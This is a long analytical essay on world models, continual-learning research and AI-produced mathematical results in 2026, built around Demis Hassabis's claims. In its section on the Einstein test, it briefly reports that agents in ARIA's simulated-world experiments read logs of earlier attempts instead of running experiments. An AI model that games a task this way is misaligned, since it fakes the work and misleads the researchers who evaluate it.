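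In the Minecraft experiments, Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with a stronger agent, a version of Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller models for text and images, trained to imitate the same human players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, against Dreamer 4's 29%. The agents differed in more than their starting model, because only Dreamer 4 had practised after learning to imitate. But the researchers also compared agents that only imitated, and the one that started from the world model beat the one that started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma had trained on far more data. Practice in imagination then improved the results further, especially for the hardest items.

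This is probably the best evidence here for Hassabis's claim. It suggests learning to predict video can teach a network things about acting that it does not get from text and images. However, the comparison is only between two Minecraft players. Dreamer 4 cannot write a letter or book a flight, and the other player began as Gemma 3, a small general model much weaker than the leading language models of late 2026.

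Robotics researchers have started to test the same idea with "world action models", which predict both the robot's movements and the video that should result. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) cites two papers on these models. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that one such model generalised more than twice as well to new tasks and surroundings as leading vision-language-action models. *Fast-WAM* tested whether the robot needs to predict video while it is working. A model that learned to predict video in training but skipped this step when acting did about as well as models that predicted video first, and was much faster. Removing video prediction from training reduced performance far more.

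If that result holds up, Hassabis may be right that robots need to learn from video how the world works, but wrong about the reason. The knowledge would help mainly by shaping the network's weights in training, and the robot would seldom need to predict the result of an action before moving. However, the models that did predict first usually generated one future and followed it, whereas V-JEPA 2 compares many. Comparing possible futures should matter most when a mistake is hard to undo.

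There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for leading general models. Neither GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 nor its successor's in the humanoid test required a video-trained simulator. Such a simulator might help with the failures with dishes and laundry, but a better camera, a sense of touch or more practice with that particular hand might help just as much.

A fair test would be reasonably simple to design. The same Gemini model could try to load the same dishwasher twice, once with a learned simulator for trying out its movements, and once with equal computing time for ordinary reasoning or for writing its own simulation in MuJoCo. The second condition is necessary because extra computation alone often improves a language model's results. The test should also include tasks where mistakes can't be undone, such as stacking wine glasses, because simulating a fall first is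 of little use when a robot can drop a plastic cup and try again.

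## Research on continual learning

A person who breaks a wine glass while loading a dishwasher will probably be more careful with the next glass, even a month later. A language model with fixed weights can learn from the accident only while a description of it is in the context window. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but cannot form new ones.

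Ordinary use doesn't supply correct answers to train on, but developers could partly make up for this by treating users' corrections as training data. The greater difficulty is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, warns that enough updates from even well-intentioned users would probably make a model forget its original training.

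### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with two weights, a and b, can show the problem. Suppose task A needs a to be 1 and doesn't use b, so its loss is 10(a − 1)². After training on task A, a is 1 and b is still 0. Task B needs the two weights to add up to 4, and its loss is (a + b − 4)². Training on task B raises both weights equally, because a small increase in either reduces the loss by the same amount. It stops at a = 2.5 and b = 1.5, where the loss on task B is 0 but the loss on task A has risen from 0 to 22.5.

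Keeping a at 1 and raising b to 3 would have solved both tasks. But task B's loss doesn't depend on how well the network does task A, so nothing in the training algorithm favored that solution.

One remedy is to mix examples of task A into the training for task B. This works, but Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that the amount of stored data then grows with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), needs no old examples. Hassabis was one of the authors. EWC adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

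L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is to task A, which is roughly how sharply the loss on task A rises when the weight moves. λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

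In the example, F is 20 for a and 0 for b. With λ = 1, the penalty is 10(a − 1)², and training now ends at a = 1 and b = 3, which solves both tasks. If changes to b were penalized as strongly as changes to a, training would stop at a = 1.25 and b = 0.25, with a loss of about 0.6 on task A and 6.25 on task B. The network would remember the old task but hardly learn the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, errors on the first task climbed steeply as soon as the second began. Protecting all the network's weights equally preserved the first task but left too little capacity for the second, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) let the network do both. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or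 better. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, whereas with EWC it learned several.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

EWC is harder to apply to a released language model. The method estimates the importance of each weight when one task ends and another begins. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' agent could recognise a change of game by itself, but an office assistant may switch between tax, emails and travel plans within a minute. EWC would also have to protect everything the model had learned from trillions of tokens, so few weights might be left free to change much.

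### Loss of plasticity

After long training on changing tasks, a network may also lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. Sutton's group demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) with a series of thousands of image-recognition tasks. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but keeps giving new random weights to a few units that contribute little. This solved the problem in the image experiments and in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning.

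A network that keeps its ability to learn may still forget what it learned earlier. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how two well-known game-playing algorithms lost their ability to learn when the games kept changing. A different activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input) reduced this problem but did not stop new learning from interfering with what the network had already learned.

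The remedies may conflict. EWC makes important weights harder to change, which leaves less capacity for new learning, while continual backpropagation frees capacity by resetting units that seem unimportant. It might reset a unit that is needed only once a year, for example to prepare the annual accounts.

### Memory replay and sleep

For his PhD in neuroscience, Hassabis studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain that seems to deal with both problems. He looked at how it fits new knowledge into what a person already knows. In an April 2026 interview at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, he said that the brain does this "amazingly well", partly by replaying important episodes during sleep.

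According to the usual explanation of how sleep consolidates memories, summarised by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the hippocampus quickly records the day's events. During sleep it repeatedly replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and extracts general rules from many experiences. Hassabis mentioned REM sleep, when most dreaming happens, but Behrouz and colleagues associate this transfer mainly with slow-wave sleep and say REM sleep connects new memories with old ones.

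In 2013, DeepMind borrowed an idea from brain research for its first Atari program, DQN. DQN stored its past experience and trained on it repeatedly, so that the latest few seconds of play did not dominate its learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) came from a different finding about the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and if researchers selectively shrink them, the mouse loses that skill.

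Replay is easier for an Atari program than for an LLM. A company could replay only a small sample of an LLM's trillions of training tokens each night, and it would also have to store the user conversations it wanted the model to learn from.

### What products do instead

Companies have mostly avoided these problems by not updating a model's weights between releases. Hassabis agreed with his Y Combinator interviewer that the current methods are "duct tape". These methods reproduce some parts of human learning quite well.

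| Method | What changes | Human ability it reproduces | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | Nothing permanent | Keeping track of a job and correcting mistakes during it | Any memory after the session ends |
| Saved notes | A file or database outside the model | Remembering facts, preferences and written procedures | Skills that are hard to put into words |
| Retrieval | A searchable collection of documents | Looking something up | Realising that a document matters when no search would find it |
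| Frequent retraining | The weights, for all users at once | Gaining broad new knowledge and skills | Learning one firm's work while doing it |

Transformer compares Claude, which stores information about its chats in a separate database, to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his body.

How much a context window can hold depends on what goes into it. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. But a million tokens of live video is only about 20 minutes, according to Hassabis. At that rate, video of a month of waking life would take roughly 1.4 billion tokens. Hassabis also objected that a context window keeps everything, including what is unimportant or wrong, and that finding the relevant part takes work even if the memory is perfect.

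There are still good reasons to store new information in notes rather than in a model's weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running LLMs safely, recommends that developers first add new information to the notes or the searchable documents, watch how the model uses it, and train only on what proves stable. It also recommends that they change the weights rarely and then check that old abilities still work. The paper points out that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model. An accounting firm can delete a note about a client, but it may be unable to remove the client's figures once they are in weights that other firms also use.

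Changing the weights also raises doubts about earlier safety tests. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the stored codes in its released file, and proves that training stays within the permitted range. This is useful for software that depends on the file staying the same, but learning still changes the model's behaviour, so an earlier safety review may no longer apply.

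### Nested Learning and Hope

In November 2025 Google presented Nested Learning, which tries to fill a gap between a transformer's two kinds of memory. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, responds to everything in the context window but retains nothing afterwards. The feedforward layers, which store much of the knowledge from pre-training, never change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, replaced the fixed layers with a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. After every C tokens, a block changes its weights θ as follows:

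θ ← θ − η Σ gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at token t, which measures how changing each weight would affect the loss. The sum covers the last C tokens, and η sets the size of the change. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still contain it and can help restore it.

The model can be trained with the ordinary next-token prediction loss, so it can learn from any text it reads without anyone marking its answers. However, a model that learns to predict an accounting firm's emails may not learn to do its accounts well.

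Google built a model called Hope as a proof of concept, combining these blocks with a component that learns how to change itself. In one experiment, models had to translate Manchu and Kalamang, which they had not seen in pre-training, using material supplied as input. An ordinary model could learn either language alone, but when it learned both in turn, its performance fell almost to its level before learning either. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both in turn and did nearly as well as the ordinary model had with each alone.

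With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope also averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, against 53.4% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. But the transformer did better on all six tests of recalling details from a short text, a skill an accountant's assistant would need. On one of those tests, it scored 67.3% and Hope scored 41.9%.

These models are far smaller than Gemini, and learning two languages one after the other is much easier than learning on the job for a year. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". They regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size must forget some things to store new ones.

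### Models that write their own training data

*Language Models Need Sleep*, which shares two authors with *Nested Learning*, addresses limited capacity by adding more during a "sleep" phase, when the model activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what its faster blocks have recently learned. The older weights don't change, which protects old knowledge, but a model that kept learning for years would presumably need many unused weights.

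A "dreaming" phase follows, in which the model writes its own training data. This part builds on a 2025 method called SEAL, and works roughly like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of training examples about it.
2. Separate copies of the model each train on one set.
3. Each copy takes a test. For a factual passage, it answers questions without seeing the text.
4. The model receives a reward for the examples that improved a copy's result, so it learns to write more useful ones.

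Behrouz and colleagues tested how well models could answer questions about Wikipedia passages that were no longer in their context. The model learned from a single passage in one version of the test and from 200 in the other.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
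| Sleep (four levels of memory) | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Plain fine-tuning barely helped, so most of the improvement came from training on examples the model wrote itself. Even the best method got fewer than half of the answers right. A model with the passage in its context window would presumably do much better, so notes the model can read in context still seem preferable for simple facts. The reward also depends on questions with known answers, which an office assistant would rarely have.

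The sleep method succeeded 80% of the time on visual puzzles from the ARC series, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 0% for a model that only had examples in its context. However, the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had excluded any that the model could not solve under standard settings.

Test-time training, which scored 10% on the same puzzles, changes some of a model's weights while it works on an input. In the usual form, these changes last only as long as the input does, so they may help with the current puzzle but not with later ones. *Nested Learning* therefore classifies the method as a kind of in-context learning.

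### Attempts to build models that keep learning

Hassabis said in Davos that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Google has presented Hope as a research model, not a new version of Gemini.

The start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model contains what an employee would learn about the company over several years. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin imagine everyone having a personal model that is always training. Separate models would reduce the risk of one client's figures reaching another client, but each would need its own safety tests.

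Researchers are also trying to make larger models change themselves. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a 27-billion-parameter language model that adjusts its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) reports that they gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and that larger models were better at this. Downes thought the paper might one day count as a major turning point. But restoring a lost ability is probably easier than gaining a new one from experience, because suitable weights are known to exist in the undamaged model.

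World models need to keep learning too, as Sutton argues. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, 2026) describes a world model that adapts while planning. Ying Wang developed it with colleagues including LeCun. Adapting this way would help a robot whose model had learned about full wine glasses and now had to move an empty one, which would weigh less than the model predicted.

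### Whether continual learning is necessary

Hassabis and Sutton consider learning from experience essential to intelligence, while Amodei thinks longer context windows and greater scale may be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that continual learning was the first reason Patel gave for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading labs do. It also calls it a paradox that LLMs have far more memory than any human but cannot build up knowledge over time.

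Anterograde amnesia is a useful test of Hassabis's view that learning is "synonymous with intelligence". People with this condition can still reason, hold a conversation and use expertise from before the illness, and few people would call them unintelligent. That is a good reason to doubt "synonymous". But they would find it very hard to start a new job, which supports Patel's more practical argument. Some patients can also learn physical skills through practice they do not remember. An LLM with saved notes is almost the reverse, since the notes can record what happened in each practice session but the model's underlying skill does not improve.

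Amodei's position is more plausible than it may sound. An LLM trained on most published work on accounting starts with more knowledge of the field than most trainees gain in a year, so it has less left to learn. What remains, such as a firm's procedures and its clients' habits, might fit into a long context window. Berman and colleagues' robot tests showed that newer models are also better at learning within that window, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 while playing them. But those tasks were short, so they don't show whether a model would still be improving after six months, when its notes might fill thousands of pages and contradict each other.

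*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, comes closest to a direct test. It compared eight methods on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Some changed only the instructions the model received, others changed its weights, and two compressed its context.

A method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights fixed. When a model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn, GEPA raised its accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once GEPA had rewritten the instructions for biology. A model with fixed weights can therefore still forget a skill if its instructions are overwritten. Only SDFT, which changes the weights but trains the model to stay close to its previous answers, finished with all three skills at or above their starting level.

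However, SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn new facts and retain the unchanged ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Among the methods that trained the weights, only GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gained on new facts without losing old ones. GRPO got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, a task with weaker feedback.

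In another experiment, which was more like office work, agents carried out chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised the success of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Training the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model raised its success from 0% to 40%, but it learned from a stronger agent's examples rather than its own experience. Both models' success fell to nearly zero on ten-step chains.

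The researchers concluded that changing the instructions alone is not enough in most situations. This partly supports Hassabis, but it does not refute Amodei, whose argument is about much larger models with much longer context windows. The study also left out ordinary retrieval, which would be the obvious way to handle a changed fact on Wikipedia.

Their way of measuring progress would suit a better test, though. They train a model on a series of stages and calculate its forward transfer:

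FWT = average over k of (R₍k−1, k₎ − R₍0, k₎)

R₍i, k₎ is the model's accuracy on stage k after it has learned from the first i stages, and the average starts at the second stage. If each stage were a month at an accounting firm, forward transfer would measure how much learning from the work of January to May helped the model with June's work before it had trained on any of June's. A model that had only memorised its old cases would score close to zero. A similar measure, backward transfer, compares the model's accuracy on January's work at the end of the year with its accuracy on that work at the end of January.

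A decisive test would give two copies of a leading model the same real job for a year. One would have fixed weights, a long context window, notes and retrieval, while the other would also update its weights. Both would use the same total amount of computing. A new human employee would do the same job for comparison, because both models might stop improving after a few months while the human continued. If the copy with fixed weights improved as much as the other copy and the human, Amodei would be right about this kind of work. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it would be hard to run because the model's developer would probably release a better model before the year was over.

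## Scientific discoveries by AI and the claim that it is not yet creative

Hassabis expected AI to answer very hard questions before it could ask good ones. In July 2025 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. But he said that current systems clearly could not come up with a conjecture that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, would consider deep. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

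### Three levels of creativity

Hassabis has described three levels of creativity since at least 2022. The lowest is interpolation, or averaging what a system has seen. A program trained on millions of pictures of cats can draw an average-looking cat this way. The next level, extrapolation, goes beyond the examples. AlphaGo did this in 2016 with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which used an idea nobody had thought of in thousands of years of play. The highest level is invention, which would mean creating a game as good as Go rather than a good move in it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) say the discussion that led to their essay started with a 2023 talk at MIT in which Hassabis presented the same levels.

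He also explained why invention is harder to automate. Someone could ask a human designer for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn, takes more than a lifetime to master, and can be played in an afternoon. A program can measure the playing time, but it has no way to score beauty. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because every game ended in a win or a loss. Hassabis told Fridman that a system can discover new things by combining a model of what people already know with a search, but the search needs an objective. He didn't think a simple search would be enough to find a good scientific question.

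The line between extrapolation and invention is less clear than the Go example suggests. The rules of a game can fit on a page, so a program that tries out new rules is also searching a space, only a much larger one. Whether people call the result a new move or a new game depends on what they treat as fixed. A clearer difference is how easily the result can be scored. A strong Go move wins games, but players may need years to find out whether a new game is deep.

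### The Einstein test

In January 2025, Hassabis asked whether an AI system could have come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). He seems to have first described a version with a cut-off date to Fridman that July. Developers would give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it arrived at special and general relativity. He has since changed the details several times, in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025) and in the conversation published by Hassabis and Manyika.

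 The last version in the table comes from IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a discussion at the Indian Institute of Science.

| Date of the statement | Training text ends | Theory to find |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| September 2025 | 1901 | Special relativity (1905) |
| Early 2026 | 1910 | General relativity (1915) |
| February 2026 | 1911 | General relativity (1915) |

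The cut-off date changes the test considerably. A system with a cut-off of 1900 would have to discover special relativity before it could start on general relativity. With a cut-off of 1910, it could read about special relativity and about Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which was his first step towards the general theory. It would still have to do the hardest part of the work.

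Special relativity shows why a program would find it hard to score a new theory. Physicists of the 1880s thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, light going back and forth along an arm of length L in the direction of motion should take

(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Along an arm at right angles, it should take

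(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Michelson and Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and did not find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink in their direction of motion. If the first arm shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times are equal. Einstein's theory contains the same factor but needs no ether, and it derives the shrinking from more general principles about space and time.

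The two theories predicted the same result for this experiment, so a program that rewarded only correct predictions would not have ranked Einstein's higher. Physicists preferred it largely because it explained more with fewer assumptions and led to further discoveries.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) bases his argument that LLMs cannot make creative leaps on a similar point about general relativity. He distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving consequences) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for abduction. He also disputes the theory that creativity is a form of data compression, because Einstein had very little data to compress.

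Mercury's orbit, for example, turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, or one degree in about 8,400 years. A system trained to find the shortest description of the planets' movements could keep Newton's law and add a small correction for Mercury. It would gain almost nothing from rebuilding the theory of space and time. But this is an argument against one way of training a system. A model also trained to look for contradictions between theories would gain more from rebuilding it, because Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light.

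Hassabis has not specified what the researchers would ask the system. If they asked it to "find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity", they would be supplying the question, and he considers coming up with the question the hardest part. If they asked it only to "discover something important in physics", it might discover something other than general relativity, and they would have to decide whether that was as good.

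*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) independently develops the idea, proposing to test whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The system can ask for experiments that would have been possible at the time. This seems a sensible addition, because few scientists make discoveries only by reading.

Another way to avoid giving away the answer is to invent a world with its own laws. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, had AI agents experiment in simulated worlds to find their hidden rules. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Even an unpublished answer is therefore difficult to hide from a capable agent.

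### Models trained only on old texts

Nobody can reliably remove knowledge of relativity from Gemini, so running Hassabis's test requires training a model from scratch. Several groups have begun doing this on a small scale.

*GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. A typical LLM is trained on 25 to 500 times as much text.

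A sister model, GPT-1900, learned from 22 billion tokens. Its developers trained it further on old physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradicted the physics of its time. For example, light can knock electrons out of a metal, but making dim red light brighter doesn't help, which is hard to explain if light is only a wave. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later one did better. The score is hard to interpret because there is none from a physicist of 1900 to compare it with.

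The task was also much easier than Einstein's. The developers chose the observations and told the model that these posed a problem, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results mattered. Apparently nobody has shown a model of this kind arriving at relativity by itself.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult too. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard GPT-1900 had trained on some text from after 1900, and presents a cleaner version. A library may list a book under the date of its first edition even though the scanned copy has a modern preface. The developers also know the right answer, so they might accidentally reward a model for sounding like Einstein.

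In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, the largest of these models that they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in a blog post, also titled *Introducing talkie*, that 1931 is also the current cut-off for American copyright. Relativity was published too early to test whether talkie could rediscover it, but the model could be tested on nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938.

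For now, failure in such a test would be weak evidence about whether LLMs can be creative. A modern model with 3 billion parameters, trained on so little text, would not discover relativity either, and it could not do most of what GPT-6 Astra does. The most capable models learned to reason partly by solving millions of problems with checkable answers. Developers could make the comparison fairer by giving a model trained on old text similar practice in arithmetic and logic, without including any modern physics.

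### The mathematical results of 2026

AI produced much better evidence about creativity in mathematics, where it solved several problems that people had worked on for decades.

| Result | Who posed the question | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture refuted | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture refuted in three or more dimensions | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | A short calculation |
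| Unique Games Conjecture proved | Subhash Khot, 2002 | The proof checker Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | Lean |

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof. In each case, a person had asked the question.

These problems also suit the methods Hassabis has long used. He told Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Proving a given theorem in Lean meets all three conditions. Coming up with an important question also involves a huge number of possibilities, and perhaps there is enough data or a simulator for it, but it lacks a clear objective.

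### How to beat Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is the best example here for judging novelty, because readers need only a little number theory to follow its main idea. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance, but Erdős found a way to have many more.

Two grid points that are a steps apart horizontally and b steps vertically have a distance of √(a² + b²). The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways:

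65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

Each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, counting both directions and both orders. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all of them one unit away.

The two sums come from the factors of 65, which are 5 and 13. With the imaginary unit i, the square root of −1, each of these primes splits into a pair of factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

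Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and these are the two sums of squares. Every further prime that splits this way doubles the number of neighbours. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow very quickly. The number of pairs ends up at about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below n^(1 + δ).

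In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Its construction replaces the numbers a + bi with larger number systems that contain many more roots. The numbers a + bi have degree 2, and 5 splits into only one pair of factors among them. In a system of degree 2d, a single prime can split into d pairs, which gives 2^d ways to choose one factor from each pair. The construction can therefore reuse the same few primes in bigger systems and no longer needs larger primes.

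Not all of these choices lead to usable neighbours, but enough of them do. Suppose the number of points grows like A^d and the number of neighbours per point like B^d, where B is greater than 1. Then each point has about n^δ neighbours, with

δ = log B / log A

If A were a million and B were 1.2, for example, δ would be about 0.013. This is small but doesn't shrink as n grows, so the new arrangement eventually beats Erdős's grid by any given factor.

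This works only if the numbers in the larger systems do not become too sparse as d increases. They become too sparse in most series of number systems, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964, in work unrelated to distances between points, that there are endless series in which they don't.

The construction extends Erdős's idea with a theorem that was 62 years old. This is a long way from drawing an average cat, though a sceptic could call it recombination. It also resembles Hassabis's description of what great scientists do. According to The Singju Post, he told the All-In Summit that they may spot a pattern in another subject that fits the problem they are working on. Geometers had not found this connection in 80 years, and most believed that no such arrangement existed.

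### New ideas in the other proofs

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has an inverse, since anyone who knows x + y² and y can work out x. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches a small area, is 1 everywhere. Keller's conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse. To refute it, one needs a map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place.

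The AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² combinations. The search must therefore have had some guidance, though a short counterexample doesn't show how much of that guidance came from a general idea.

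The Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new idea. It concerns large sets of rules that each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell sets in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from sets in which hardly any can. If he is right, no fast algorithm can do better than the standard approximation methods for many practical problems.

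OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is one expert's opinion, but few people are better placed to notice if the construction was already in the literature.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, always takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof released on 26 October. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a similarly fast algorithm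 on 16 October with no human input.

The simpler proofs suggest that people could have found the algorithm with existing methods, and probably didn't look hard enough because they expected it not to exist. AI may have an advantage with such problems. A young researcher takes a large risk by spending five years trying to refute what nearly everyone believes, while a company can let a model try for a week and lose only the computing time if it fails.

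The result on matrix multiplication contradicts a more specific statement by Hassabis. In July 2025 he gave faster matrix multiplication as an example of what AlphaEvolve could do, and described such advances as incremental. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the best known exponent, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Finding the best possible exponent, and showing that the experts' guess was wrong, is more than an incremental advance.

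The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these problems, but proving it would not necessarily be the best evidence of creativity. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Mathematicians have known for more than a century that a proof would be important. Hassabis used the hypothesis to explain what AI lacked. He told Manyika that he wanted a system that could come up with something like it, which he thought was much harder than solving a difficult problem.

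### Whether AI can pose good questions

Solving a hard problem usually involves posing smaller ones. A mathematician who cannot prove a theorem directly looks for a lemma, an intermediate statement that might be easier to prove and would imply the theorem. Choosing a lemma means guessing what is true and useful, much like choosing a conjecture. A system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture would have to make many such choices well.

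But a lemma is a good choice if it helps to prove the theorem, and Lean can confirm this within minutes. Riemann's question had no such test. AI has therefore shown that it can ask useful questions when it already has a goal, but not that it can choose the goal.

Computers have been proposing conjectures for a long time. In the 1980s a program called Graffiti generated statements about networks, and mathematicians including Erdős worked on some of them. The more recent Ramanujan Machine looks for new formulas for famous constants, such as

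e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − ...)))

Stopping at the 6 gives 2.71875, close to the true value of 2.71828. The program can check such a formula to hundreds of digits but cannot prove it. So the claim that AI cannot come up with conjectures is false if taken literally, and was false long before 2026. Hassabis doubts that AI can come up with deep conjectures.

The depth of a conjecture is hard to judge. In his conversation with Fridman, Hassabis suggested that a good hypothesis splits the possibilities roughly in half, so that researchers learn a lot whether it is true or false, and that it must be testable with current technology. These criteria are useful, but the Riemann hypothesis would not meet them, because nearly all experts expect it to be true and nobody has proved it in 167 years.

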